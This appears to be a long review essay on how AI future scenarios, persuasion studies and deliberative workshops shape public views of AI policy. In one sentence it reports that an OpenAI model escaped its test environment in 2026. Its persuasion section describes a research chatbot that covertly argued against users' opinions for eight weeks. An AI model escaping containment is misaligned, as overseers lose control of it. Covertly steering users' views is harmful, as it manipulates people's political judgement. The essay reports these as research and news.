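A scenario could distort people's priorities without changing their support for any policy. Critics often argue that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The participants came from the United States, except for 1,500 in the second experiment who came from Britain.

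Each participant in the treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI's threat to humanity's existence, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third.

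These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people. In that experiment, people in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

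These findings count against the idea that worrying about one kind of harm automatically makes people worry less about another. But participants rated the harms separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, as an assembly with limited time must. A stricter experiment would have people read a scenario and then divide a fixed budget between the two harms.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a related point about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show whether stories about future catastrophe influence which problems governments regulate and which research they fund. A minister could neglect present harms after reading *AI 2027* even if most voters still worried about them.

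### How these shifts compare with deliberate persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provide a useful comparison for judging an effect of 0.5 SD. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups that used chatbots for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

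The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. The As-If Machine's effect was larger than that on attitudes to satellite security and smaller on attitudes to science funding. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different questions and people probably had firmer views on the economic policy than on satellites. Even so, writing a story for a few minutes can move people's attitudes as far as an argument designed to change them. An effect that large is a concern for organisers who want to find out what participants already value.

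Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think survey experiments exaggerate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because in ordinary life a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Their point applies less to mini-publics, whose members have agreed to read the material and spend hours discussing it. The experiments above may therefore be a better guide to how vivid stories would affect a mini-public than to how they would affect people who come across them online.

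Material also seems to be more persuasive when people take an active part. In British experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with an AI model changed political opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. The satellite results fit this, since people who helped write a story changed their attitudes more than people who read one. A workshop that asks residents to act out or write about a future city may therefore influence them more than a printed scenario would, even if its organisers see it as a way for residents to express themselves.

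### Telling learning from manipulation

A change of opinion can come from learning or from manipulation, and the size of the change does not show which. Felix Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses this process by deceiving them. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out how people arrived at their new opinions.

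In the As-If Machine experiments, some participants realised for the first time how much they depended on satellites, for card payments as well as navigation, and one theme in their feedback was that never carrying cash was probably a bad idea. These people seem to have learned something true and relevant. Others complained that the story was implausible, including one who called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". This was the most common criticism in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed the most.

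The science story also depended on a causal claim. The designers instructed the software to include a hospital scheduler who explains that the loss of a federal grant has cut specialists in training from 20 to 12, and that waiting times have tripled as a result. Participants who accepted this might have learned how training grants affect patients, or might have mistaken an invented case for a typical one. Their answers to questions about science funding would be the same in either case. Some participants doubted the link, and others said they had become so absorbed in their own medical problem that they stopped thinking about funding as a policy.

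People's own impressions are not much help either. The Harvard audience became more confident in their estimates of the risk from AI. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity, but successful propaganda also makes people more confident. In the As-If Machine experiments, participants' sense of control over their stories was unrelated to their policy attitudes, so feeling in control doesn't seem to protect people from influence.

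Better questions would help show why a scenario changes support for a policy. After presenting a scenario about AI agents running a benefits office, organisers could ask participants which of the described systems already exist and which the writer invented. They could also ask separately how likely the events are, how bad they would be, and how well each policy would work. Hoes and Gilardi split up one of their questions after the first experiment because they realised it might mix likelihood with impact. If support for licensing rises because participants now understand how a licence would prevent an error, they have a reason they can explain and others can check. If support rises but their answers to all these questions stay the same, the scenario has probably influenced them in some other way.

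Researchers can also look for changes in opinions that the material gave people little reason to revise. In the May 2024 experiment with mock news articles, the article about AI's risks also reduced people's trust in science to solve problems, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. Readers may have reasonably generalized from AI to other technologies, or the article may have put them in a more negative mood overall. Asking about unrelated subjects, such as vaccines or railways, would help distinguish between these explanations.

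A delayed questionnaire can show how much of a change was temporary. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes only immediately after the writing task. If the effect on satellite attitudes faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.67 SD to roughly 0.24 to 0.28 SD after a month. Even a lasting change might rest on a false belief.

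The most informative experiment would vary both the quality of the evidence and the vividness of the story. Suppose researchers want to know how a scenario affects support for licensing AI agents. Outside experts identify one strong and one weak argument that licensing would prevent accidents. Some participants read one of these arguments in a plain summary, while others read it in a vivid story with the same facts. The invented figures below show the percentage of each group that supports licensing, with two possible results for the story.

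| | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 42% | 50% |
| Vivid story, first possible result | 52% | 60% |
| Vivid story, second possible result | 43% | 60% |

In the first result, the story adds 10 points however good the argument is:

(60 − 50) − (52 − 42) = 0

In the second, it adds 10 points to a strong argument but only 1 point to a weak one:

(60 − 50) − (43 − 42) = 9

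The second result would be good evidence that vividness helps people understand and use sound reasons. The first would suggest that the story persuades people whether or not its reasons are sound, so organisers should be reluctant to treat the extra support as a considered judgement. None of the experiments described above made this comparison, or even compared a vivid text with a dull one containing the same facts.

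A citizens' assembly is too small to run such an experiment on its own members. For an experiment that compares two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

With 300 people in each group, as Ashkinaze and colleagues planned, the smallest difference an experiment could reliably detect is 0.23 SD. With an assembly of 40 split into two groups of 20, it is 0.89 SD, which is larger than any effect on policy attitudes in the As-If Machine experiments. A design that compares weak and strong arguments, with and without the scenario, needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison, or roughly 2,400 to detect a difference of 0.23 SD. Organisers could run this larger experiment online before the assembly meets and rewrite any scenario that makes weak arguments as persuasive as strong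 ones.

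## Why people find bad AI futures easier to imagine than good ones

A scenario that passed this test could still mislead organisers, because people arrive with their own pictures of AI. If participants can describe its harms in detail but its benefits only vaguely, they may ask for caution partly because they have no clear idea of what they would give up. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) calls this difference in detail the imagination gap. It is easy to confuse with pessimism, which is a belief that bad futures are more likely, and with a considered preference for safety.

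### Five scenarios without a good one

The three are hard to tell apart in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), a set of five stories that British officials wrote in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts. The officials worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit that November and published the set in April 2025.

They began with 27 uncertainties about AI, such as whether developers would run short of computing power. They grouped these under five headings: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each heading, they defined two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives:

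2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations

The officials then checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that did not make sense together. This left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and interesting. When writing the stories, the officials restored some of the detail that the extremes had left out, and scored each story from 1 to 5 under every heading.

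None of the five scenarios describes a good future, and the officials intended this. They wanted departments to test new policies against the scenarios, so they left out any new action by the British government. Most of their experts thought a good outcome would require government action, so a good scenario would have broken that rule.

Good futures were coherent. The experts thought close cooperation between countries would fit well with safe systems and wide use of AI. But no scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, and in the only one that scores 3, few people use AI much.

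The officials added a "vision of a positive AI future", but it is a list of possible benefits, such as faster drug design and less paperwork for hospital staff. The bad futures have plots. In one, a global conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, so independent developers learn to build AI that needs less computing power. By 2030, terrorists are using it to develop biological weapons. A week later, a reader would find that story much easier to retell than the list.

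### What 32 members of the public made of them

The office hired the research company Thinks to find out how the public felt about the scenarios. Thinks brought together 32 people in three places. They had varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, and each attended two workshops.

At the first session, held in person, participants discussed what they knew about AI and how much priority to give to safety, capability, wide use and constraints. They then went through summaries of the five scenarios and revisited their priorities. At the second session, held online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of their views and discussed who should deal with the main risks and opportunities.

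| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Independent developers release powerful AI agents to everyone, and accidents and attacks follow | Hoped for medical advances, but thought life there would be frightening and chaotic |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate many jobs, and the public turns against AI | Saw the job losses and the backlash as inevitable |
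| AI "Wild West" | Many groups, including authoritarian states, run their own systems, and the authorities struggle to cope | Feared sophisticated fraud and felt powerless |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very capable AI spreads through the economy, and nobody can fully test it | Expressed the most open fear, and found the benefits large but hard to picture |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | Liked it best, and worried mainly about wasted money |

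Participants wanted AI to be useful, but they agreed that safety should come first and would accept less capability to get it. The wording made this answer likely, because the facilitators described a safer system as reliable, well understood and appropriately used, and few people would object to that. However, participants also favoured constraints, which the facilitators described less attractively, as things that could slow AI's development. Participants saw constraints as a way to get safety, so their caution was not only a reaction to favourable wording.

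Participants' preference for AI Disappoints is harder to interpret. One participant liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". But the other four futures all described things going wrong, so someone who chose it might still have preferred a future in which AI cures diseases and most people keep their jobs, if that had been an option.

The officials report that participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, and acknowledge that the scenarios probably contributed to this. Facilitators told participants at the start that the scenarios focused on risks, and reminded them during the session that better futures were plausible. Such reminders may not help much, since in Green and Brock's experiment, labelling a story as fiction made almost no difference to how much it influenced readers.

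Participants also took some of their ideas about benefits from the handouts, including better medicine in the first scenario and automated shopping in the third. They might well have thought of more benefits if the handouts had described more. The Government Office for Science updated the scenarios in June 2026 and added one called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

In the officials' defence, participants expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the stories can't have created all of the worry. But this is evidence about how people felt, and someone who is very worried about AI can still describe its benefits in detail. The officials combine the two issues when they write in their summary that participants found opportunities "harder to grasp and value". Better material might help people grasp a benefit, but if they grasp it and still don't value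 it, the organisers have learned something they wanted to know.

### Students who invented their own futures

Vicsek and Pinter avoided one-sided material by giving their interviewees no scenario. They interviewed 60 students, aged 19 to 23, at universities in Budapest, half in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. None of the students was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in IT.

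The interviewers asked each student to imagine a bad long-term future involving AI and robots, and a good one, without considering how likely either was. Separately, they asked what the student expected to happen. If they had asked only about "the future of AI", a student who talked only about disasters might have been predicting them or just describing the first thing that came to mind.

More than half of the students still said that the bad future was easier to talk about, and a smaller number said the good one was. For the bad future, they readily described machine uprisings, robot dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and abstract, such as hopes for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes.

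The students expected something quite different. Most thought that the disasters in films contained some truth but were greatly exaggerated, and those who thought such things possible usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. They considered modest improvements, such as household help from robots, more achievable. Many therefore had a clearer picture of the future they thought less likely.

This complicates the critics' argument that people judge an event likely because they can easily imagine it. The students seem to have noticed that their mental pictures came from films and discounted them. But Carroll's experiments on that effect compared groups who had imagined different events, and these interviews had no such comparison. Without films like *The Terminator*, the students might have thought a robot uprising even less likely.

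The good and bad futures also differed in scale. In the bad ones, society had collapsed or machines ruled it. The good ones looked much like the present with fewer chores, and comfort was their most common theme, especially in the earlier interviews. By 2024–25, students drew more on their own use of AI and worried more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. But even with this experience, they often found a good future hard to describe.

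### Whether films cause the gap

Vicsek and Pinter think the students lacked stories about good futures more than the will to imagine them. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another pointed out that a world where everyone is happy offers less drama. Scenario writers are also tempted by drama, and experts who vote for the most interesting futures may well choose the most troubled ones.

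Films about robots are a plausible reason the students found bad AI futures easier to imagine than good ones, but interviews can't establish this. People may find harm easier to describe than benefit whatever the subject. It would have been useful to ask the same students about good and bad futures for public transport, which few films have dealt with. If the gap had been just as wide, films about robots would not be the main cause.

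The measurement is also open to dispute. Vicsek and Pinter judged how vivid each future was by reading the transcripts, and they suspect wishful thinking in some students who found the good future easier to imagine. They may be right, since one student said it was easier because they wanted it. But researchers risk bias when they explain away answers that count against their theory. Independent raters who did not know the theory could instead have counted the people, places and events in each description.

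A sample of 60 students in one city also cannot show how common the gap is. Vicsek and Pinter note that young people have probably seen more dystopian fiction than older people, which could widen the gap. Earlier research suggests that young and well-educated people are less afraid of AI, which might narrow it. Nearly all the students' references were to Western films, and people who grew up with other stories about robots might answer differently.

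### How the public rated 71 short scenarios

If the problem is that people have too few good futures to picture, supplying some should help. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about very short scenarios of what AI might do within ten years. The 71 scenarios ranged from "creates many jobs" to "destroys humanity". Each person rated a random 15, on scales that the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100.

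| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did, though even the experts' average rating for overall value was slightly negative. The public's ratings also varied less across scenarios. Experts rated the likelihood of AI destroying humanity at −76 and of AI helping them with their tasks at 87, while the public's ratings were −20 and 39. Brauner and colleagues think the experts hold a more nuanced view of what AI might do.

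Chance explains only a little of the experts' wider spread. Each scenario got about 25 ratings from experts (119 × 15 ÷ 71) but about 232 from the public (1,100 × 15 ÷ 71), so the experts' averages are much less stable. Across the 71 scenarios, the experts' average likelihoods have a standard deviation of about 38 points, compared with 29 for the public. Allowing for chance reduces the experts' figure only to about 37.

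The narrow spread could mean that the public couldn't picture most of these developments clearly, since people have little reason to rate one vague idea very differently from another. It could also mean that they answered in a hurry. The public gave AI that destroys humanity an overall value of −43, and AI that "knows my secrets" −46. Few people would, on reflection, consider losing their secrets worse than human extinction. Half of the public sample finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes, although it included 75 scenario ratings and other questions. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick emotional reactions more than careful thought.

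The public reacted negatively even to some good outcomes. Respondents were told to assume each development had come true before rating its overall value. The public still gave "creates many jobs" a value of −5 and "increases the wealth of many people" −10, while the experts gave them 44 and 39. Perhaps people did not believe the premise, or disliked the idea of AI so much that no outcome could make up for it. In either case, describing a good future in only a few words doesn't seem to improve people's reactions much.

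The experts' views are not a neutral standard for judging the public's. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through professional networks and published email addresses, and 62 of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed rather than as experts. People who have built a career on AI also have reasons to think well of it.

### Whether the public is right to worry

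A simpler explanation for all these results is that people have good reason to worry about AI. If so, an organiser who tries to correct the imagination gap would be trying to talk people out of a sound judgement.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critique of two optimistic essays about human-level AI, supports this view. It argues that people outside the industry, particularly in poorer countries, tend to want more precaution, a fairer distribution of benefits and more local control. The people whom the essays present as the main beneficiaries of AI had no part in writing the vision. If they seem unmoved by it, they may have imagined it and want something else. However, the claim about public opinion has thin support, because *The Compulsory Imaginary* cites only two works for it, one of which is about nuclear power.

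The British workshops provide better evidence. Besides recoiling from frightening stories, participants expected large companies to keep most of the gains from AI, asked who would buy anything in a country full of unemployed people, and wanted the government to tax AI profits to pay for retraining. People who say this can picture economic growth but doubt that they will get a share of it.

The German ratings suggest that the public is partly worried about the wrong things. Compared with the experts, the public thought it more likely that humans would lose control of AI (18 against −24) and much less likely that AI would favour certain groups of people (13 against 67), although biased systems were already in use. Films, where losing control of AI is a familiar plot, could explain both differences.

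A fear that comes from a film can still be correct. After an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in 2026, the public's answer about control looks more reasonable than the experts'. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like science fiction.

People can also be right to worry about AI and still find good outcomes harder to imagine than bad ones. Suppose a call-centre worker is deciding whether to support a law that would slow down AI. She can picture losing her job in detail, but the best outcome she can picture is a robot that washes the dishes, so she supports the law. Given those two outcomes, she is right. If she could picture AI leading to a treatment for her father's dementia just as clearly, she might oppose the law without changing her values. She might also still support it, which would give organisers much better evidence that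 she puts security first.

Organisers could test whether participants put safety first because bad futures are easier to imagine. They could give participants good and bad futures of equal length and detail, with causes, dates and characters in both. If participants still put safety first, the imagination gap is not a good explanation for their choice. The British officials could not test this in their workshops because they had no good future to compare with the bad ones.

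### Backcasting as a remedy

Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, which requires participants to describe a future they want and work backward to how it could be reached. Forecasting projects current trends forward, so a group that dislikes those trends will mostly produce warnings.

The Government Office for Science's instructions for policymakers begin with a short story about the preferred future. The group then draws a timeline from that future back to today and decides what would have to happen at each point. They link steps that depend on each other, separate the steps they control from the ones they can only influence, and plan how to act on both.

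Bad futures usually have causes and turning points, and a group can add these to a vague hope for better healthcare by working backward from a specific goal. For example, the group might want every patient in 2036 to get a diagnosis within a day from an AI system and a doctor who is accountable for the system's mistakes. By 2034, hospitals would need to have tested the system on their own patients. Before that, perhaps in 2031, parliament would have to decide who compensates a patient after a wrong diagnosis. Next year, the health ministry would need to start recording how often such systems fail.

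The office also describes a more modest version for countries that can't control how AI develops. The group rewrites the parts of each existing scenario that its own government could change, rather than inventing a new world. This would suit a citizens' assembly that has already read some gloomy scenarios, because it gives the members something to do with them. The 32 people in the British workshops discussed how to reduce the risks and achieve the benefits, but they started from the office's futures rather than one of their own.

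*Entangled AI* (Köves, Feher and colleagues, 2024) describes a backcasting exercise about AI, held in Hungary in the summer of 2022. The 16 participants included AI developers, academics, a lawyer and a journalist. Most worked with AI, and all but one were men. At the first of two one-day workshops, they wrote headlines from an ideal future and discussed them in changing groups. The researchers combined the results into a single vision, which the participants revised. At the second workshop, small groups set goals for 2060 and worked out what would have to happen by 2050, 2040 and 2025 to reach them.

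The participants imagined much more than dishwashing robots. In their ideal 2060, AI helps humanity live within the planet's limits, its designs are open to everyone, people can choose not to use it, and the profit motive matters less than it does now. Some problems are solved without any technology. Many people would reject parts of this vision, but it is detailed enough for them to say which parts.

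Köves and colleagues believe that the method helped the group avoid pessimistic and extreme outcomes, which is unsurprising because they asked for an ideal future. They did not measure how well participants could describe good and bad futures beforehand, or compare them with a group that spent two days in ordinary discussion. Participants who work with AI may already have had plenty of ideas about its benefits. Vicsek was one of the researchers on this project, so her later recommendation of backcasting is not independent.

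The workshop in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* came closer to involving the general public. Its participants turned the futures they wanted into action plans under eight headings. But the workshop was meant to develop ideas about openness, and it too did not test whether people find bad futures easier to imagine than good ones.

Backcasting could also replace one bias with another. A group that spends two days on a future it likes may stop noticing what could go wrong. People also disagree about what a good future is. The Government Office for Science lists the pace of development, open access to powerful models and the distribution of benefits as points of disagreement. If a technology company pays for the workshop, its hopes could easily become everyone's starting point. Vicsek and Pinter warn about this themselves, and want several competing visions and a real say for marginalised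 groups.

A test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to backcasting or to an equally long discussion of AI, then ask everyone to describe one good future and one bad one. Raters who did not know which group each person had been in would count the concrete details. These invented figures show two ways in which the gap could shrink by the same amount:

| | Details in bad future | Details in good future | Gap |
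|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Backcasting, first possible result | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Backcasting, second possible result | 9 | 6 | 3 |

In the first result, people have become better at imagining good futures, while in the second they have only become worse at imagining bad ones, which would prepare them poorly for deciding how to regulate AI. The researchers should also ask about a subject the workshop did not cover. Someone who has spent two days planning the future of hospitals will have a lot to say about hospitals, but if they still describe a good future for schools in a single sentence, they have learned one hopeful story without learning how to imagine others.

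## How the choice of scenario and the form of the question shape the result

Backcasting lets participants describe a future they want, but organisers usually choose its subject beforehand. Some organisers write the whole story and others leave most of it to the participants. In both cases, the opening premise can determine much of the result before anyone speaks.

### A premise that participants could not question

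The organisers of the Brussels citizens' jury wrote its premise, in which software rations electricity during a shortage. They recruited through online and street campaigns, and an algorithm picked 20 people from about 100 volunteers. Each session lasted eight hours. Fourteen people came to the first, 12 to the second and nine to the third.

The jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar. They then worked out whom the system would affect, which values were at stake and what rules would protect those values. In the last session they wrote stories of up to 15 lines about a good or bad future with the system, illustrated with pictures from the image generator DALL-E. Although the jurors wrote the stories themselves, every story was set in a city that had already handed the decision to software.

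Pop Stefanija and Heyman told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. They were using guidance ethics, a method in which people discuss how to introduce a technology responsibly, not whether to introduce it. They considered the excluded question legitimate, but their project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The case strongly supports critics who say that the author of a scenario sets the agenda.

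The jury ended with seven principles. The system must:

- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people
- check a household's situation before cutting it off
- exclude data that could lead to discrimination
- collect as little data as it can while still working properly
- let people audit its algorithms, with explanations in plain language
- take users' objections into account.

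Few people would reject any of these values, but in a shortage they conflict. The software can't tell which households are disadvantaged without collecting data about them. It also can't guarantee everyone's primary needs if there is too little electricity to meet them. The jurors ranked their values, but the ranking doesn't show how much privacy they would give up to keep one more frail person warm.

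The principles were vague partly because the system did not exist. Jurors repeatedly asked what data it would use and how it would decide, and nobody could tell them. The organisers could have invented answers, for example that the system reads medical records. The jurors would then have had something definite to accept or refuse, but their verdict would have depended on an invented detail.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman think the jury brought in the experience of people whom experts usually leave out, though they admit they also limited it. Members of local energy-sharing groups could have appeared as witnesses, but practical difficulties and the researchers' own assumptions about who counts as an expert kept them out.

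### Futures that participants wrote

Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025), in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, gave participants more choice over what to discuss. In July and August 2024 they held workshops on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany and three and a half in Japan. Participants tried some AI tools, formed small groups and chose to discuss education, public services or the arts.

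Each group began with a question the organisers had written, such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" The members wrote the direct consequences in a ring around the question, then the consequences of those in the next ring, and so on for up to four rings. Facilitators handed out cards about known risks to counter overly optimistic ideas. The group voted on which consequences most deserved discussion and rated how likely and serious they were. It then agreed on an aim, mapped who would gain or lose from it, and worked backward from a future in which society had achieved it.

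The organisers tried to let groups leave the technology out by writing on the worksheet that applying it "is not a must". All 14 groups still included generative AI in their desirable future. In a questionnaire at the end, every German participant and 96 per cent of those in Nigeria and Japan agreed that it could be part of a desirable future.

Hohendanner and colleagues find this noteworthy because the worksheet allowed for a future without AI, but the earlier tasks made that option harder to choose than it appears. By the time participants read that line, they had used AI to make a greeting card and had mapped the consequences of a world where AI was already established. They then had to describe an aim that would secure the benefits and reduce the harms they had listed for that world. A group that wanted smaller classes and no AI tutors would have had to discard most of its work.

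The participants may also simply have liked AI. They had volunteered for the event, and before it began their average attitude towards AI was between 3.88 and 4.15 out of 5 in the three countries. Roughly four in five had already used AI to generate text. Fourteen groups are also too few to rule out some dissent. If one group in ten would normally leave AI out, the chance that all 14 would include it is still:

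0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23

Results from the wider series suggest that the format does not force everyone to say yes. In *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags report on 284 participants in six countries, some of whom discussed facial analysis technology. One of the opening questions was what would happen if the police used it. Between 75 and 100 per cent of participants, depending on the country, said the technology could be part of a desirable future.

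Legally binding rules were supported by 93 per cent of those who discussed generative AI and 96 per cent of those who discussed facial processing. People can easily agree that a technology "could" be part of a good future, because each person can imagine whatever rules would make it acceptable to them.

The organisers of the workshop on openness in AI put the questions in a different order, asking participants to picture the world they wanted to live in before asking what part AI might play in it. But the participants were invited specialists rather than a random selection of the public. More than half of the 75 people who registered worked in universities, and most of the others came from non-profit organisations, industry and government.

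Participants worked in the same groups of seven to nine throughout, and broadly agreed that they wanted a world with shared prosperity, respect for human rights and democratic control of AI. They disagreed about how to turn this vision into action. Some proposals would have legally required companies to open up their AI models, while others would have restricted openness where it could cause harm. The proposals also differed on whether openness is a goal in itself, whether making more systems open matters more than helping people use them, and whether openness achieves much without good governance.

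If the organisers had sought consensus, participants might well have kept the vision and dropped these differences. But according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, the researchers identified the tensions mainly by finding proposals that were hard to reconcile, and seldom from open disagreement. One person could have made two conflicting proposals without noticing. The researcher who led the analysis had also helped lead the workshop, so an outsider might have sorted the proposals differently.

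### Asking people to imagine going without

An older survey directly addressed the question that the Brussels facilitators discouraged. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 Americans to think of uses for an AI system of the time and for a much more capable one five to ten years later. Participants picked the task they thought AI would change most. They described and rated the harms and benefits of developing AI for that task, then those of never developing it. Finally, they said whether it should be developed, and 83 per cent said yes.

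People's ratings of the world without the application predicted their verdict better than their ratings of the world with it. The harm they expected from going without the application was the strongest predictor of a yes (a regression coefficient of 0.27), and the benefit they expected from going without it was the strongest predictor of a no (−0.20).

Two participants' answers about AI that would buy people's groceries suggest why. Both thought people would lose some help with a dull chore if nobody developed it. The participant in favour of developing it thought the benefit of going without would be less reliance on technology, while the one against thought people would have to "go outside and interact in society". Researchers could easily have missed this if their survey had asked only about the risks of automated shopping.

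The order of the questions may also explain the finding. Participants answered the questions about going without just before giving their verdict, so those answers were fresh in their minds. Mun and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped these questions, so nobody knows whether answering them changed anyone's verdict. About 86 per cent of participants had said at the start that such technology should exist.

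Another problem was that the question combined two options, "banning or not developing" the application. Someone might be glad that nobody had built an AI shopper and still oppose a law against it. Participants also chose their own applications, so they never had to judge one that they didn't want but a company or a police force did.

Even so, organisers could borrow the idea with little effort. The Brussels jurors could have spent an hour describing how the city would handle a shortage without AI, perhaps by cutting off each district in turn for two hours. They could then have compared the software with that plan.

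### Scenarios shared between the public and industry

The British government took a more collaborative approach to finding out what AI skills people would need. The research company Ipsos recruited 45 members of the public for five online workshops, totalling 13.5 hours over four weeks. Participants discussed AI in the home, leisure, transport, education, healthcare and work (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026, *AI Skills for Life and Work*).

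For each subject, the organisers supplied a summary of current uses and an invented character, such as Rajiv, a 32-year-old who is wary of AI because he worries about his data. Participants said what they expected in two, five and ten years, what skills people would need and what would make the changes acceptable. The researchers turned these answers into draft scenarios, basing the structure on the government's 2023 scenarios about advanced AI.

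In a companion report with the same title, Seaman, Douglas and Radukic (2026) describe how 105 employers, employees and AI specialists then judged whether the drafts were feasible and helped to finalise them. The final charts show the expectations of the public and of these stakeholders side by side, so readers can see where they differ. But industry had the final input, because after these workshops the project moved on to preparing material for policymakers without asking the 45 people for their approval.

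It makes sense to ask industry whether an expectation is feasible. For instance, one stakeholder pointed out that household devices with more powerful AI would need better batteries. The drafts also contained things the public wanted, such as the power to override an AI system. A company can usefully say what an override would cost, but the cost doesn't settle whether people are right to want one.

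The organisers' question about skills also influenced the results. Most participants did not expect to need more skills to use AI over the next ten years, because they thought devices would become easier to use. They were more interested in controlling when AI was used and in being protected from its risks. Seaman and colleagues acknowledge that participants often found skills hard to describe or did not think them necessary, so the researchers sometimes had to interpret other concerns as skills.

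The report lists "discernment", the ability to recognise AI and its output, among the skills people need. This could mislead a minister into paying for courses on how to spot AI-generated pictures, when participants generally thought that whoever used AI to make something should have to say so.

The results were also old by the time they appeared. The public workshops ran from May to September 2024, and the government published the report on 28 January 2026, at least 16 months later. By then, most of the two-year period that participants had tried to picture was over. They had expected home devices to change little in that time, and some had suggested that AI might answer emails without supervision within five years.

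The participants' wish for privacy and human control may well have outlasted their forecasts. The rules they asked for are more likely to be out of date, because people who thought unsupervised AI was years away had little reason to ask for rules about it.

### Why open statements produce agreement

The Brussels jurors produced principles that almost anyone could accept, and the specialists in the openness workshop agreed until they had to decide what to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran into a similar problem with simulated people while developing AI agents to represent individuals in discussions of AI policy (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). To test the agents, they had a language model write 368 character sketches based on the make-up of the American population, and had AI play the characters.

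In each of 1,000 discussions, five agents, each representing one simulated person, helped draft three to ten rules for swarms, which are large teams of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Of the 1,000 final policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. The rule may be sensible, but it is easy to agree on because it leaves open which actions need approval. Someone who wants a human to approve every email and someone who worries only about bank transfers could both support it.

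The researchers therefore gave the agents a fixed budget to divide between four priorities, so giving more to one meant giving less to the others. On privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and giving people ownership of their data.

Anthis and colleagues scored how well a group's budget matched what each simulated person had wanted:

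match = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences on the four priorities)

If a person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gave 25 to each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the match is 80, meaning the group spent a fifth of the money differently from how this person would have.

| How well the result suited the simulated people | Their own group | Another group |
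|---|---|---|
| Found the rule they most wanted | 90% | 69% |
| Rating of how well the rules represented them | 4.65 out of 5 | 3.97 out of 5 |
| Match with their preferred budget | 75.0 out of 100 | 68.8 out of 100 |

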